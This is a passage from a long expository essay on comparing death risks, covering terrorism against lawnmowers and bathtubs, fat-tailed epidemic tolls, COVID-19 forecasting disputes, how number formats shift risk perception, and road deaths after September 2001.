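Whether terrorism is deadlier than lawnmowers depends on the years chosen. Lawnmowers kill 69 people a year, which is more than terrorists kill in the first two rows and fewer than in the last two. Bathtubs kill 431, more than terrorists do in every row. The objection therefore undermines the lawnmower comparison but not the bathtub one, and Alexander grants that people probably overestimate terrorism.

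His example of the Haitian earthquake of 12 January 2010 shows the problem more clearly. Using his toll of 100,000 and a period of about five years, earthquakes in Haiti kill an average of about 20,000 people a year if the count starts the day before, but zero if it starts the day after. The zero average would be a bad reason to stop reinforcing buildings. He suggests using a fixed period, such as the last fifty years, but admits that any starting date is somewhat arbitrary.

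Some dangers have never killed anyone, so averaging past deaths gives zero whatever the starting date. Their expected annual deaths are instead the yearly chance of an event multiplied by the average number of people it would kill. Alexander supposes that a giant asteroid hits the Earth every ten million years and would now kill a billion people, which gives 1,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 100 expected deaths a year. He also supposes that a stolen nuclear weapon kills three million people once a century, which gives 30,000 a year. Craters provide evidence of how often asteroids strike, but the rate of one nuclear attack per century is an assumption.

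Alexander's influenza example contains a serious error. He puts the worldwide toll at about 20,000 in an ordinary year and 100 million in 1918, so the average over the past century falls from about a million a year to 20,000 once 1918 drops out of the period. But ordinary influenza seasons kill about half a million people a year, some 25 times his figure. Over a century that comes to 50 million deaths, about as many as in 1918. Even with his toll of 100 million for 1918, dropping that year would cut the average from 1.5 million to half a million a year, which is a large change but much smaller than the fiftyfold drop his figures give.

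### Thin and fat tails

Lawnmower deaths are thin-tailed, meaning yearly tolls stay near their average. The accidents have separate causes, so a death in Ohio does not make one in Texas more likely. If the yearly toll follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 69, its standard deviation is about 8, and the chance that it will reach twice the mean in a given year is less than one in a trillion.

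Fenton and Neil (2018), in *Are lawnmowers a greater risk than terrorists?*, point out that one terrorist cell can kill many people in an attack and then attack again. A thousand New Yorkers could die from terrorism next year, but not from mowing lawns. Fenton and Neil also note that lawnmower deaths would stop being independent if many machines had the same dangerous fault, so the important difference is whether one cause can produce many deaths, not whether the hazard is found at home.

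In a fat-tailed distribution, a few extreme events make up much of the total. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, or power law. If the smallest event counted kills *m* people, the chance that an event kills more than *x* is

*P*(*X* > *x*) = (*m* / *x*)^*α*.

This chance falls as *x*^(−*α*), so a smaller exponent *α* means a fatter tail. Zipf's law, which Steinhardt used for catastrophes, has *α* = 1. The table shows how *α* affects the frequency of events ten times as deadly, and the mean death toll if the smallest event kills one person.

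| *α* | Chance of exceeding a toll ten times as high | Deaths from events ten times as deadly | Mean toll |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/1,000 as large | 1% as many | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1/100 as large | 10% as many | 2 |
| 1.13 | 1/13 as large | 74% as many | 8.7 |
| 1 | 1/10 as large | Equally many | Infinite |
| 0.62 | 1/4 as large | 2.4 times as many | Infinite |

The third column shows why the mean can be infinite. With *α* = 2, events that kill 10 to 100 people cause a tenth as many deaths in total as events that kill 1 to 10, and events that kill 100 to 1,000 cause a hundredth as many. The contributions shrink fast enough that their sum is finite. With *α* = 1, every group contributes equally, so the sum grows without limit as groups are added. For *α* above 1, the mean is *αm* / (*α* − 1), which grows rapidly as *α* approaches 1.

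A disaster cannot kill more people than are alive, so the true mean death toll is finite. But when the fitted *α* is 1 or less, the mean depends heavily on the largest possible event, which is probably missing from any historical record.

### Why short records usually look too safe

Suppose a danger has a 1% chance each year of killing 10,000 people and otherwise kills nobody. Its expected annual deaths are 100. A fifteen-year record has an 86% chance (0.99^15) of containing no disaster, so most records give an average of zero. The other 14% give an average of at least 667 deaths a year. Over many records these errors cancel out, but a person who has only one record will usually underestimate the danger.

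The same thing happens with continuous distributions. With a Pareto exponent of 1.13, about 91% of events are smaller than the mean. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) calculate that an average from this distribution needs about 10^14 observations, far more than the number of pandemics there will ever be, to be as reliable as an average of 30 observations from a normal distribution.

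When a record contains no events, the rule of three, applied earlier to catastrophes that kill 10% of humanity, gives an upper limit for the rate. If events occur independently at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of *n* years without one is *e*^(−*rn*). This equals 5% when *rn* is about 3, so at rates above about 3/*n*, a period that long without an event would have less than a 5% chance. Fifteen years without an event are therefore consistent with a rate of up to about 3/15 = 0.2 a year, or one event every five years.

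The United States had no attack on the scale of September 11 from 2002 to 2016. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the average rate of such attacks is still 0.2 a year, though the most likely rate is much lower. At 3,000 deaths per attack, the upper limit would mean 600 expected deaths a year, more than the number of bathtub drownings. The whole period from 1970 to 2016, with one such attack in 47 years, gives a narrower range of 0.0005 to 0.12 attacks a year, or about 2 to 360 expected deaths. Bathtub drownings exceed even the top of that range, but the calculation leaves out attacks larger than any in the record.

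### Do epidemics have an infinite mean?

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied 72 epidemics that killed more than 1,000 people each, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19. The median toll was 76,000 and the mean was 4.9 million. The Black Death, the Plague of Justinian and the 1918 influenza together account for nearly three quarters of the deaths.

Taleb, a former trader known for his book *The Black Swan*, and Cirillo, a mathematician, estimated the tail from the 25 epidemics that killed more than about 200,000 people. Because a Pareto distribution has no upper limit, they first transformed each toll *y* with

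*φ*(*y*) = *L* − *H* log[(*H* − *y*) / (*H* − *L*)],

where *L* is the lowest toll considered and *H* is the world's population. The formula barely changes tolls far below *H*. The Black Death's 137.5 million becomes about 138.7 million, for instance. But as a toll approaches the whole population, the transformed value goes to infinity. They could therefore fit an unbounded distribution to the transformed tolls and then convert the result back into possible numbers of deaths.

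The estimated *α* was about 0.62, which would make the mean infinite without the limit. With the limit, epidemics above the threshold had an estimated mean of 20.1 million deaths, compared with 13.9 million in the historical sample. Epidemics above the threshold make up 34.7% of the list, so the mean for the whole list rises from 4.9 million to about 7 million. On this estimate, averaging the recorded tolls understates the mean by about 30%.

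Cirillo and Taleb conclude that nobody should compare deaths from contagious diseases with deaths from car accidents or falls from ladders. They checked the fat tail by randomly changing every toll by up to 20%, and by leaving out between one and seven epidemics at random. The mean still appeared infinite each time. But the original estimate of *α* has a large standard error, with a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 1.7. They acknowledge that more data could point to a finite mean.

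The physicist Álvaro Corral reanalysed the same 72 epidemics in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020) and found that the data do not establish a power law. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the death tolls follow a normal curve, fits the data just as well and has a finite mean. Artificial tolls that he generated from a log-normal distribution showed the same patterns that Cirillo and Taleb had taken as evidence for an infinite mean.

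A power law should also give roughly the same exponent wherever the tail is taken to start. Corral's estimate of the exponent rises from 0.34 for epidemics with more than 33,000 deaths to 0.45 for those with more than 360,000, and it exceeds 1 for the very largest. The 21 largest epidemics fit a power law well, but so do the largest tolls in many of the samples he simulated from a log-normal distribution. The record contains too few very large epidemics to tell the two distributions apart.

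Corral also has a good reply to the test that left out some epidemics. Removing events from a list cannot correct for events that were never on it. The list has only the Black Death between 735 and 1485, and Corral found that it omits ten Spanish epidemics that each killed more than 10,000 people.

Epidemics still differ from lawnmower accidents. Corral calculated the expected final toll of an epidemic that had already killed a million people, as COVID-19 had when he first submitted the paper. The historical average for such epidemics was 21 million deaths. The log-normal model gave 109 million, and the power law gave an infinite expected toll. Corral calls only power laws "fat-tailed", but a log-normal distribution this wide is also fat-tailed in the ordinary sense that a few events dominate the total. His result weakens the claim of an infinite mean much more than it weakens the objection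 to comparing averages.

### Taleb and Ioannidis on forecasting COVID-19

In June 2020, Taleb and the epidemiologist John Ioannidis debated what the pandemic had shown about forecasting. The organisers' account, the International Institute of Forecasters' *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020), notes that both saw a failure. Ioannidis thought governments needed forecasts and had received bad ones, while Taleb thought a single predicted toll was the wrong thing to ask for.

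*Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner, 2020) lists some very large errors. One model predicted more than 23,000 deaths within a month of the US state of Georgia reopening, but 896 people died. Earlier models of swine flu had predicted 3,100 to 65,000 deaths in Britain, where 457 people died. The paper recommends forecasting a range of outcomes with probabilities, checking models against results and abandoning extreme scenarios once good data make them implausible.

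Taleb (2020) argued in his opening statement that forecasters would have been wrong even if their numbers had turned out right. If *α* is at most 1, past averages do not settle near any value that could serve as a forecast. Policy should instead depend on how bad the worst cases could be, just as Dutch engineers build dykes for extreme sea levels rather than average ones. This argument does not require proof that the mean is infinite, since the average would also be a poor guide for building dykes if floods followed a log-normal distribution.

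Some COVID-19 forecasts were too high, but others were too low. Gelman (2020), in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, recalls that Ioannidis himself had estimated in April that fewer than 40,000 Americans would die that season. By mid-June the toll was over 100,000. Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, surveyed 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public in April 2020. The experts were more accurate but still substantially underestimated the pandemic.

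Later evaluations support the complaint that many models were poor. About two thirds of the American models in *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* predicted case numbers no better than assuming no change. *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* found that 16 of 22 models gave statistically inaccurate ranges, mostly because modellers were overconfident. The best models were quite accurate. Gelman, a statistician, concluded that Taleb was right about single-number forecasts, but that forecasting a whole distribution is also very hard.

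Ioannidis and colleagues also accused Cirillo and Taleb of extreme selection bias for using only the 72 most noticed outbreaks. Thousands of others may have killed more than 1,000 people without entering the historical record. Taleb and colleagues replied that a study of extremes should select extremes, and that random samples of 30 epidemics from the list gave similar tails.

Both sides are partly right. As in Marani and colleagues' data, missing small epidemics make the typical one look too deadly. If 5,000 are missing here, the average toll could fall from 4.9 million to about 70,000. But the death toll of the great epidemics would stay the same, so expected annual deaths from epidemics would barely change, and the missing small outbreaks matter little for a comparison with yearly accident deaths. Missing outbreaks with hundreds of thousands of deaths matter more, because they could change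 the estimated probability of extreme epidemics.

In another paper, Ioannidis and two colleagues calculated that in many badly affected places, a person under 65 had about the same daily risk of dying from COVID-19 as from driving 13 to 101 miles. Taleb and colleagues objected that car accidents are not contagious. Suppose a virus kills 92 people a day, about as many as died in American traffic in 2014, and its daily toll doubles every four days. After twenty days it will kill about 2,900 a day, while daily traffic deaths will stay at about 92. The comparison can therefore be accurate about one person's risk over a past season but useless for deciding whether to stop an outbreak.

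The two groups were closer on policy than the tone of their exchange suggests. Ioannidis and colleagues accepted an immediate lockdown while tens of millions of deaths seemed possible, and Taleb and colleagues wanted lockdowns to be temporary. Both favoured cheap measures such as masks. They disagreed most about long and expensive precautions. Taleb compared precaution to wearing a seat belt. Ioannidis and colleagues replied that a seat belt costs almost nothing, while a prolonged lockdown is more like forbidding people to commute. They cited an estimate that a prolonged lockdown could cause 1.4 million extra tuberculosis deaths by 2025, and argued that anyone who considers the worst case for the virus should also consider the worst case for the response.

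### Intent, precautions and public order

Another objection to the bathtub comparison is that terrorists intend to kill people. In a tweet about the lawnmower award, Taleb pointed out that "your lawnmower is not trying to kill you". Terrorists can learn from failure and look for deadlier weapons, so past deaths may be a poor guide to future ones.

Mueller and Stewart reply that most terrorists in the West have been incompetent amateurs, and that warnings of nuclear terrorism have not come true. In 2007, the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city at 20% a year. At that rate, the chance of eleven years without an explosion would be only 9%, so going that long without one is fairly good evidence against his figure. It is almost no evidence against a rate of 1% a year, at which that chance would be 90%.

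A chance that small could still matter for Mueller and Stewart's cost-benefit case. They value a life at $7.5 million, so an attack that killed three million people would cost $22.5 trillion in lives alone. Spending $115 billion a year would be worthwhile if it lowered the yearly chance of such an attack by about half a percentage point. If the chance is 1%, security measures would have to halve it. If it is one in 100,000, as one might guess from the obstacles they describe, no measure could lower it by that much. Their conclusion therefore depends on the probability of such an attack, which cannot be estimated from the record of ordinary attacks.

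They also answer the fat-tail objection by noting that tornado deaths can vary twentyfold between years and still be analyzed. But deaths from terrorism vary far more. The toll for 2001 was about 280 times the average for the other years from 1970 to 2016.

According to Our World in Data, the low death tolls from terrorism and natural disasters might be a result of the precautions themselves. Mueller and Stewart tested this for terrorism by examining 124 Islamist plots against targets in the United States after September 11. Twenty-seven went ahead in some form, ten of which killed people, and the authorities stopped the other 97. Based on the plotters' abilities, Mueller and Stewart estimate that without these arrests the yearly death toll might have been 12 or 18 instead of six.

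This is useful evidence about plots that people attempted, but weaker evidence about attacks that security measures deterred. Mueller and Stewart argue that there are few such attacks, because a determined terrorist who cannot attack an airport can easily attack a crowded street instead. But they accept that security has probably deterred attacks on aircraft, and the use of aircraft made September 11 so deadly.

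Another objection is that terrorism threatens public order. Anderson (2017), in *The Bathtub Fallacy and Risks of Terrorism*, quotes the columnist Janan Ganesh, who wrote that bathroom deaths could multiply by fifty without endangering civil order, but deaths from terrorism could not. Northern Ireland's history supports his point. From 1970 to 2015, the yearly risk of death from terrorism there was 1 in 52,000, far below the risk of death from traffic in the United States, yet the violence brought soldiers onto the streets for decades.

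In the United States, Mueller and Stewart found smaller effects than people often assume. About a quarter of Americans told pollsters that September 11 had permanently changed how they lived, but cinema attendance and domestic holiday travel rose in both 2001 and 2002. Air travel took more than three years to recover, and hundreds of people died because they drove instead. Mueller and Stewart find that counterterrorism spending costs more than it saves, even when they include high estimates for fear and economic disruption.

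One objection to the comparison is that people accept the risk from bathtubs because bathtubs are useful, whereas terrorism benefits nobody but its perpetrators. Mueller and Stewart reply that society also does little about lightning, which has no benefit either. They suggest that people tend to tolerate any hazard once its yearly risk falls to about one in a million. This does not show that people are right to tolerate such hazards.

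### Which disagreements are about facts?

Several of these disputes have factual answers, even if nobody can find them yet. They include disputes over the chance of a nuclear attack, how many attacks security prevents, the shape of the tail for epidemics and the harm done by a long lockdown. Better evidence could change the mind of anyone who cares only about saving the most lives. Anderson notes that the arguments about social order, benefits and fat tails all concern real consequences, so a person can accept them without believing that murder is intrinsically worse than an accident.

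Whether a death from murder should count for more than a death from drowning is a question of values. An assessment for the US Department of Homeland Security suggested doubling the value of a life lost to terrorism, because people dread terrorism and cannot control it. Six terrorism deaths a year would then count as twelve, still far fewer than 431 drownings. Each terrorism death would have to count as 72 drownings to make the two hazards equal. With the average of 74 terrorism deaths a year from 1970 to 2016, a weight of about six would be enough, so the weight needed to reverse the ranking also depends on the years chosen.

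Precaution against pandemics raises questions of both fact and value. Taleb and colleagues want evidence that an action is harmless whenever a mistake could threaten survival. Ioannidis and colleagues ask whether a society should prepare for an event with a 0.1% or 0.001% chance, and how much it should give up to do so. Epidemiologists can try to estimate those chances and the costs of preparing. Two people who agree on every estimate may still choose differently, because one is willing to give up more in ordinary years to avoid the worst one.

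## How do wording and number format change what people believe?

Writers can state the same risk of death per day or per lifetime, out of 100 people or out of 10,000, as a percentage or as odds. Since the 1970s, psychologists have been testing whether such choices affect readers. They usually do, but the effects range from barely noticeable to a factor of several hundred thousand.

### Per trip or per lifetime

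In the 1970s few Americans wore seat belts, though most knew that belts save lives. In 1978 Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, suggested that drivers think about one trip at a time. About one trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident, and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. The average American made about 800 car trips a year, or 40,000 in fifty years. The chances over that period are

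1 − (1 − 1/3,500,000)^40,000 ≈ 1.1% for a fatal accident, and

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^40,000 ≈ 33% for a disabling injury.

They expected the lifetime figures to work better because of an earlier experiment, in which people played a farming game and could insure against five hazards. Each hazard had an expected loss of $495, and each policy cost $500. Only 33% of players insured against a 0.2% chance of losing $247,500, and with it the farm, while 73% insured against a 25% chance of losing $1,980. People seem to ignore a danger once its probability is low enough, so giving the higher probability over a longer period might make them notice it.

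To test this, Slovic and colleagues recruited 79 people, mostly students, through a university newspaper and randomly gave them either the per-trip or the lifetime figures. In the per-trip group, about 10% (4 of 41) thought the information would change their use of seat belts, while 39% of the lifetime group expected to wear belts more. Support for a law requiring belts or air bags was 54% in the per-trip group and 78% in the lifetime group. With groups this small, the 95% intervals are wide, from about 11 to 47 percentage points for the difference in expected use and from 4 to 44 for the difference in support.

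The two groups in the experiment read different statements about seat belts as well as different time spans. The per-trip group read that wearing a belt was "just not necessary", while the lifetime group read that it was "quite important", and these statements could explain some or all of the difference between the groups. The participants were also predicting their own behaviour, and Slovic and colleagues warned that a favourable attitude might not last through thousands of safe trips. *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity* reports that Slovic and a co-worker later showed several hundred volunteers advertisements containing the lifetime figures, but the volunteers' questionnaires again measured opinions.

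Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher (2006) found a similar effect with floods. People who were given the risk for a thirty-year period thought flooding more dangerous than people who were given it for one year. The evidence that time span affects perceived danger therefore doesn't come only from one small study of seat belts, though the evidence that it changes behaviour is much weaker.

### Out of 100 or out of 10,000

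A lifetime figure tells drivers something they may never have calculated, but changing the denominator of a fraction can also affect judgments, even though it adds no information. Denes-Raj and Epstein (1994) offered people money for drawing a red jelly bean from one of two bowls. One bowl held 10 beans, one of them red, and the other held 100, nine of them red. The participants knew that the small bowl gave them the better chance, 10% against 9%, but they still felt more likely to win with the large one. Psychologists use the terms ratio bias and denominator neglect for this tendency to focus on the number of cases and overlook the total.

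*How to make a risk seem riskier* (Bonner and Newell, 2008) describes a 1997 study in which Kimihiko Yamagishi tested the same idea with well-known causes of death. Each participant rated death rates stated per 100 people and per 10,000 people. They rated cancer as riskier when it killed 1,286 out of 10,000 people than when it killed 24.14 out of 100, although the second rate is nearly twice as high. A later study by Pinto-Prades and colleagues found an effect of similar size in choices between medical treatments. People accepted a treatment with up to a 37.1% chance of death when they saw deaths per 100 patients, but only up to 17.6% when they saw deaths per 1,000.

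Bonner and Newell adapted Yamagishi's design to vary the time period instead of the population. Forty-eight Australian students rated eleven causes of death on a scale from 0 to 25, first with deaths given per day and then, about a week later, with deaths given per year. For example, they read that cancer killed 100 people every day or 36,500 every year.

| Cause of death | Deaths per day | Rating, daily figure | Rating, yearly figure |
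|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 100 | 18.90 | 19.42 |
| Diabetes | 8 | 11.40 | 13.27 |
| Motor vehicle accidents | 6 | 13.13 | 16.38 |
| AIDS | 1 | 9.42 | 11.63 |
| Average of all eleven causes | – | 13.23 | 14.53 |

Every cause got a higher average rating with yearly figures, which supports Yamagishi's result. But the average increase was only 1.3 points, and 18 of the 48 students gave higher ratings with daily figures. With daily figures, the students rated cancer 7.5 points higher than diabetes, which killed about a twelfth as many people. Their ratings thus depended much more on which disease killed more people than on a 365-fold change in the number shown.

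An earlier study by Chandran and Menon found the opposite, that a danger seems greater when it occurs "every day" than "every year". Its descriptions said only that "a significant number of people" were affected, and Bonner and Newell suggest that readers used the time span to guess what "significant" meant. If so, the results are compatible, because "every day" makes a danger feel close when readers have no count, but a large yearly count influences them more when it is given.

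During the COVID-19 pandemic, *Frequency or total number?* compared three ways of presenting infections. People judged the risk highest when they saw the total number of cases, lower when they saw a frequency with a fairly small denominator, and lowest when they saw a proportion such as 0.0001. The study gives denominator neglect only qualified support, because people seemed to group denominators into broad bins, such as 1 to 1,000 and 10,000 to 100,000. Changing the denominator affected perceived risk only when it moved to a different bin. Yamagishi's denominators of 100 and 10,000 fall in different bins, which may partly explain why his effect was so large.

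People can also give the denominator too much weight. They think better of a programme that saves 2 people out of 4 than of one that saves 2 out of 112, and some prefer saving 10 out of 10 to saving 11 out of 100. *Proportion dominance in valuing lives* links that second preference, which saves one fewer person, to faulty deliberation. A charity can therefore make its work look more effective by choosing a small reference group, while a campaign can make a danger look more serious by choosing a large one.

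### The "1 in X" effect

In a "1 in X" format, the numerator is always 1, so readers compare two risks by looking only at the denominators. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that some people will think a 1 in 700 chance is greater than a 1 in 500 chance, because 700 is the larger number.

The format may also make a single risk look larger. Pighin, Savadori and colleagues (2011) found that people judged a medical risk of "1 in 12" to be greater than an equal risk of "10 in 120", and worried about it more. Denominator neglect predicts the reverse, since ten cases are more than one. The "1 in 12" format may seem riskier because readers can easily imagine themselves as the one person affected.

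Sirota, Juanchich and colleagues (2014) ran five replications, three of which found no statistically significant effect. When they combined their results with the original ones, for a total of 11 comparisons and 1,131 participants, the average effect was 0.42 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.29 to 0.54. If we pick one person at random from each group, the one who saw "1 in X" will give the higher rating about 62% of the time.

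An experiment with 100 people would detect an effect of this size only a little more than half the time, so three failures in five are unsurprising. The pooled result is good evidence that the effect exists and that it is smaller than the original experiments suggested.

### When a risk doubles

In October 1995, Britain's medicines regulator warned that newer types of contraceptive pill doubled the risk of dangerous blood clots. *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* (Gigerenzer, Gaissmaier and colleagues, 2007) reports that about 1 in 7,000 women who took the older pills had such a clot, compared with 2 in 7,000 who took the newer ones.

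| Statement | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Relative increase | (2 − 1) ÷ 1 | 100% |
| Absolute increase | 2/7,000 − 1/7,000 | 0.014 percentage points |
| Extra clots per million women | 1,000,000 ÷ 7,000 | 143 |
| Chance of having no clot | 1 − 1/7,000, then 1 − 2/7,000 | Falls from 99.986% to 99.971% |

The warning gave the relative increase, and many women stopped taking the pill. Gigerenzer and colleagues cite an estimate of 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales in the following year. Pregnancy itself causes blood clots more often than the newer pills did, so the warning probably exposed some women to a greater risk than the one they avoided. The estimate depends on the baseline, because abortions had been falling for several years before the warning.

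Many experiments have compared relative with absolute figures, and Akl, Oxman and colleagues (2011) reviewed them for Cochrane, which summarises medical evidence. People thought a treatment's benefit was 0.41 standard deviations larger (interval 0.03 to 0.79) when they saw it as a relative rather than an absolute reduction in risk. They were also 0.66 standard deviations more willing to choose the treatment (0.51 to 0.81), though they understood the benefit about equally well in both formats.

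A relative figure omits something that an absolute one includes, but wording can change people's choices even when two descriptions contain the same information. In the best-known framing experiment, by Tversky and Kahneman (1981), a disease was expected to kill 600 people. When the choice was between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72% chose the certain option. Only 22% chose it when it was described as 400 people dying. The psychologist David Mandel objected that "200 people will be saved" might mean at least 200, in which case the two descriptions would not be equivalent. Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated the experiment with precise wording and found that the effect remained.

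### A 5% chance of extinction, or 1 in 15 million?

The largest effect of format on estimates of a rare risk appears in a survey attached to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. The organisers asked 912 college graduates, mostly from Britain and the United States, for the chance of human extinction by 2100. Their median answer was 5%, compared with 1% for the tournament's superforecasters and 6% for its experts. For extinction caused by AI, the graduates' median was 2%.

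The organisers then returned to the same group with a different question. They gave ten examples of events with known probabilities, including these:

- a fair coin landing tails, 1 in 2
- dying from lightning at some point in life, 1 in 300,000
- a newborn becoming president of the United States, 1 in 10 million

They then asked people to fill in the X in "1 in X" for each danger.

| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", after examples | Ratio |
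|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

With 8.2 billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction amounts to 410 million expected deaths, or about 5 million a year until 2100. A chance of 1 in 15 million amounts to about 550 expected deaths, or seven a year, which is a tenth of the number of people lawnmowers kill each year in the United States. A government's cost-benefit calculation could justify almost any expense or almost none, depending on which of these medians it used.

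The organisers switched from percentages to odds and added the examples at the same time, so the results don't show whether the odds format itself lowered people's estimates. The examples may have acted as anchors, numbers that pull later estimates towards themselves. Most people answering in percentages think of whole numbers between 1 and 99, while the "1 in X" question came with a list of examples extending to 1 in 10 million. The medians of 1 in 15 million and 1 in 30 million are just beyond that last example. People were also answering for a second time, and some may have taken the new question as a hint that their earlier answers were too high.

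Separating these causes would take at least four randomly chosen groups, with percentages and odds each shown both with and without examples. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results proposed a variation in which one group would see the rare examples written as percentages and another would see "1 in X" odds with common examples, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6). Anchoring would be the better explanation if the first group gave the low estimates, and the number format would be if the second group did.

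Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described a partial test on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). When the researchers removed the lowest probabilities from the list, several participants chose the lowest one that remained. This shows that the examples influence at least some people's answers. Karger says these participants may be unable to judge such small chances, or may just mean that the risk is very low. In the second case, their "1 in 15 million" isn't really an estimate.

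The lower median is hard to defend if taken literally. A 1 in 15 million chance over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100 corresponds to one extinction every 1.2 billion years, about twice as long as animals have existed. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which would give a chance of roughly 1 in 13,000 over the same period. Humans are at less risk than most mammals because they are more numerous and widespread, but nuclear weapons add to their risk. These comparisons don't support the 5% figure either, which people may have chosen because it sounded small.

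The ratio of the median for AI to the median for all causes changed very little between the two surveys. It was 40% when people gave percentages and 50% when they gave odds. People seem to have had a fairly stable view of how the dangers compared, but not of how likely each was. Such a survey may therefore be more useful for ranking dangers than for estimating how likely they are.

Examples can also improve estimates. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her that the chance of dying from lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the correct figure of about 1 in 50,000. This is only one person's guess, but it illustrates why we cannot assume that answers given without examples are people's true beliefs. Karger also recalls a regulator,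 Lina Khan, who said she was optimistic about AI and then put the chance that it would cause extinction at "maybe like 15%".

When Karger gave the interview, nobody had asked the tournament's superforecasters or experts the survey's second question. An employee of the institute, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, expected the effect on them to be smaller because the experts had already thought about the risks and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but the public's answers changed so much that even a far smaller effect would matter. If the experts' estimates fell by a factor of 1,000, rather than the public's 750,000, their 6% would become 1 in 17,000.

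Framing can affect experts too. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked AI researchers either for the year by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of having been reached, or for the chance that it would be reached within 10, 25 or 50 years. Both types of question ask about the same curve of probability over time, but the researchers' answers did not fit a single curve.

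### What people believe before they see a number

Most people have some idea of how common a danger is before they see a statistic. *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) asked college students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to estimate yearly deaths from 41 causes. Participants were first told the toll of one cause to give them a sense of scale.

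People overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. They also gave higher estimates for some causes than for others that killed just as many people. For example, they thought homicide killed about as many Americans as strokes, although strokes killed about eleven times as many.

If a cause of death kills two people a year, a guess can be too high by a hundred but too low by at most two, so careless guesses will be too high on average. Overestimates of rare causes may therefore have little to do with fear. The psychologist David Landy tested this idea, according to an article in The Conversation. Americans put the Muslim share of their country's population at around 10%, when it was slightly under 1%. Some researchers had attributed such errors to fear, but Landy found that people overestimated other small groups, such as those who had served in the military,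 by almost the same degree.

This explanation does not work for homicide and strokes, because people made different errors about them. Lichtenstein and colleagues considered several sources of such errors, including how easily people can remember or imagine an example. Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005) later tested several explanations against people's judgments in Germany, and two fit about equally well. In one, people recall cases among their acquaintances. In the other, they have a rough sense of how common each cause of death is and pull their estimates towards the average. The general pattern of errors is well established, but the reason for it is less certain.

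People can also know that a danger kills few people and still consider it a great risk. *Perception of Risk* (Slovic, 1987) reports that students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of thirty activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth. The experts' rankings followed yearly deaths fairly closely. The other groups also responded to what Slovic calls dread, which is strongest for dangers that people cannot control and that could kill many people at once. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the survey behind much of this work nearly forty years later and found similar dimensions of perceived risk.

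Some of this disagreement is reasonable, because the death tolls of nuclear accidents may be fat-tailed, in which case past yearly deaths would understate the danger. But dread also depends on factors unrelated to the number of deaths, such as whether a person chose to take the risk.

News coverage is another likely source of these beliefs. In 2025, Our World in Data compared causes of death in the United States with their coverage in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of deaths from the causes it examined but received 7% of the coverage. Terrorism's share of coverage was more than 18,000 times its share of deaths. That ratio, like terrorism's average toll, depends heavily on the years chosen.

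The mismatch does not show that the news causes the misperceptions. Editors may cover murders and attacks because readers already find them frightening. News is also mostly about what has changed since yesterday, and the number of heart disease deaths changes little from day to day. Still, a reader who judged the danger of each cause of death by the number of stories about it would be badly wrong.

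### American roads after September 2001

Fear of one risk can lead people to take another. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans avoided flying, and some drove instead. Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist who studies risk, estimated in 2004 that this switch to driving caused 353 additional road deaths in the last three months of 2001, more than died on the four hijacked planes. In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (2006), he extended the period to a year and raised the estimate to about 1,500.

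His baseline was the average for the same months in 1996–2000. Fatal crashes exceeded it in each of the twelve months after the attacks, and travel on major interstate highways also increased. The estimate of 1,500 is less than 4% of the roughly 42,000 people who died on American roads each year, so a small error in the baseline would change it greatly. The average for 1996–2000 was 41,848 deaths a year, according to the federal register of fatal crashes.

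| Year | Road deaths | Difference from the 1996–2000 average |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 42,196 | +348 |
| 2002 | 43,005 | +1,157 |
| 2003 | 42,884 | +1,036 |
| 2004 | 42,836 | +988 |
| 2005 | 43,510 | +1,662 |

By this baseline, the excess was larger in 2005 than in 2002, although far more people were flying again by then. A growing population that drove more each year could have produced some of the excess even without fear of flying. But road deaths had not been rising before the attacks. A straight line fitted to deaths in 1996–2000 slopes slightly downwards, and using it as the baseline would raise the 2002 excess to about 1,370. The timing of the increase supports Gigerenzer better than its size does, because slow growth would not explain why deaths rose just after the attacks.

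Other researchers disagree about the number of deaths and their cause. Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009) used a regression to estimate 327 additional deaths a month in late 2001, nearly three times Gigerenzer's monthly figure, and as many as 2,300 in all. Su, Tran and colleagues (2009) instead proposed that the attacks made people drive worse. They found that deaths increased in the Northeast, near the attacks, and that a larger share of fatal crashes there involved drivers cited for alcohol or drugs, which suggests stress rather than a switch from planes to cars.

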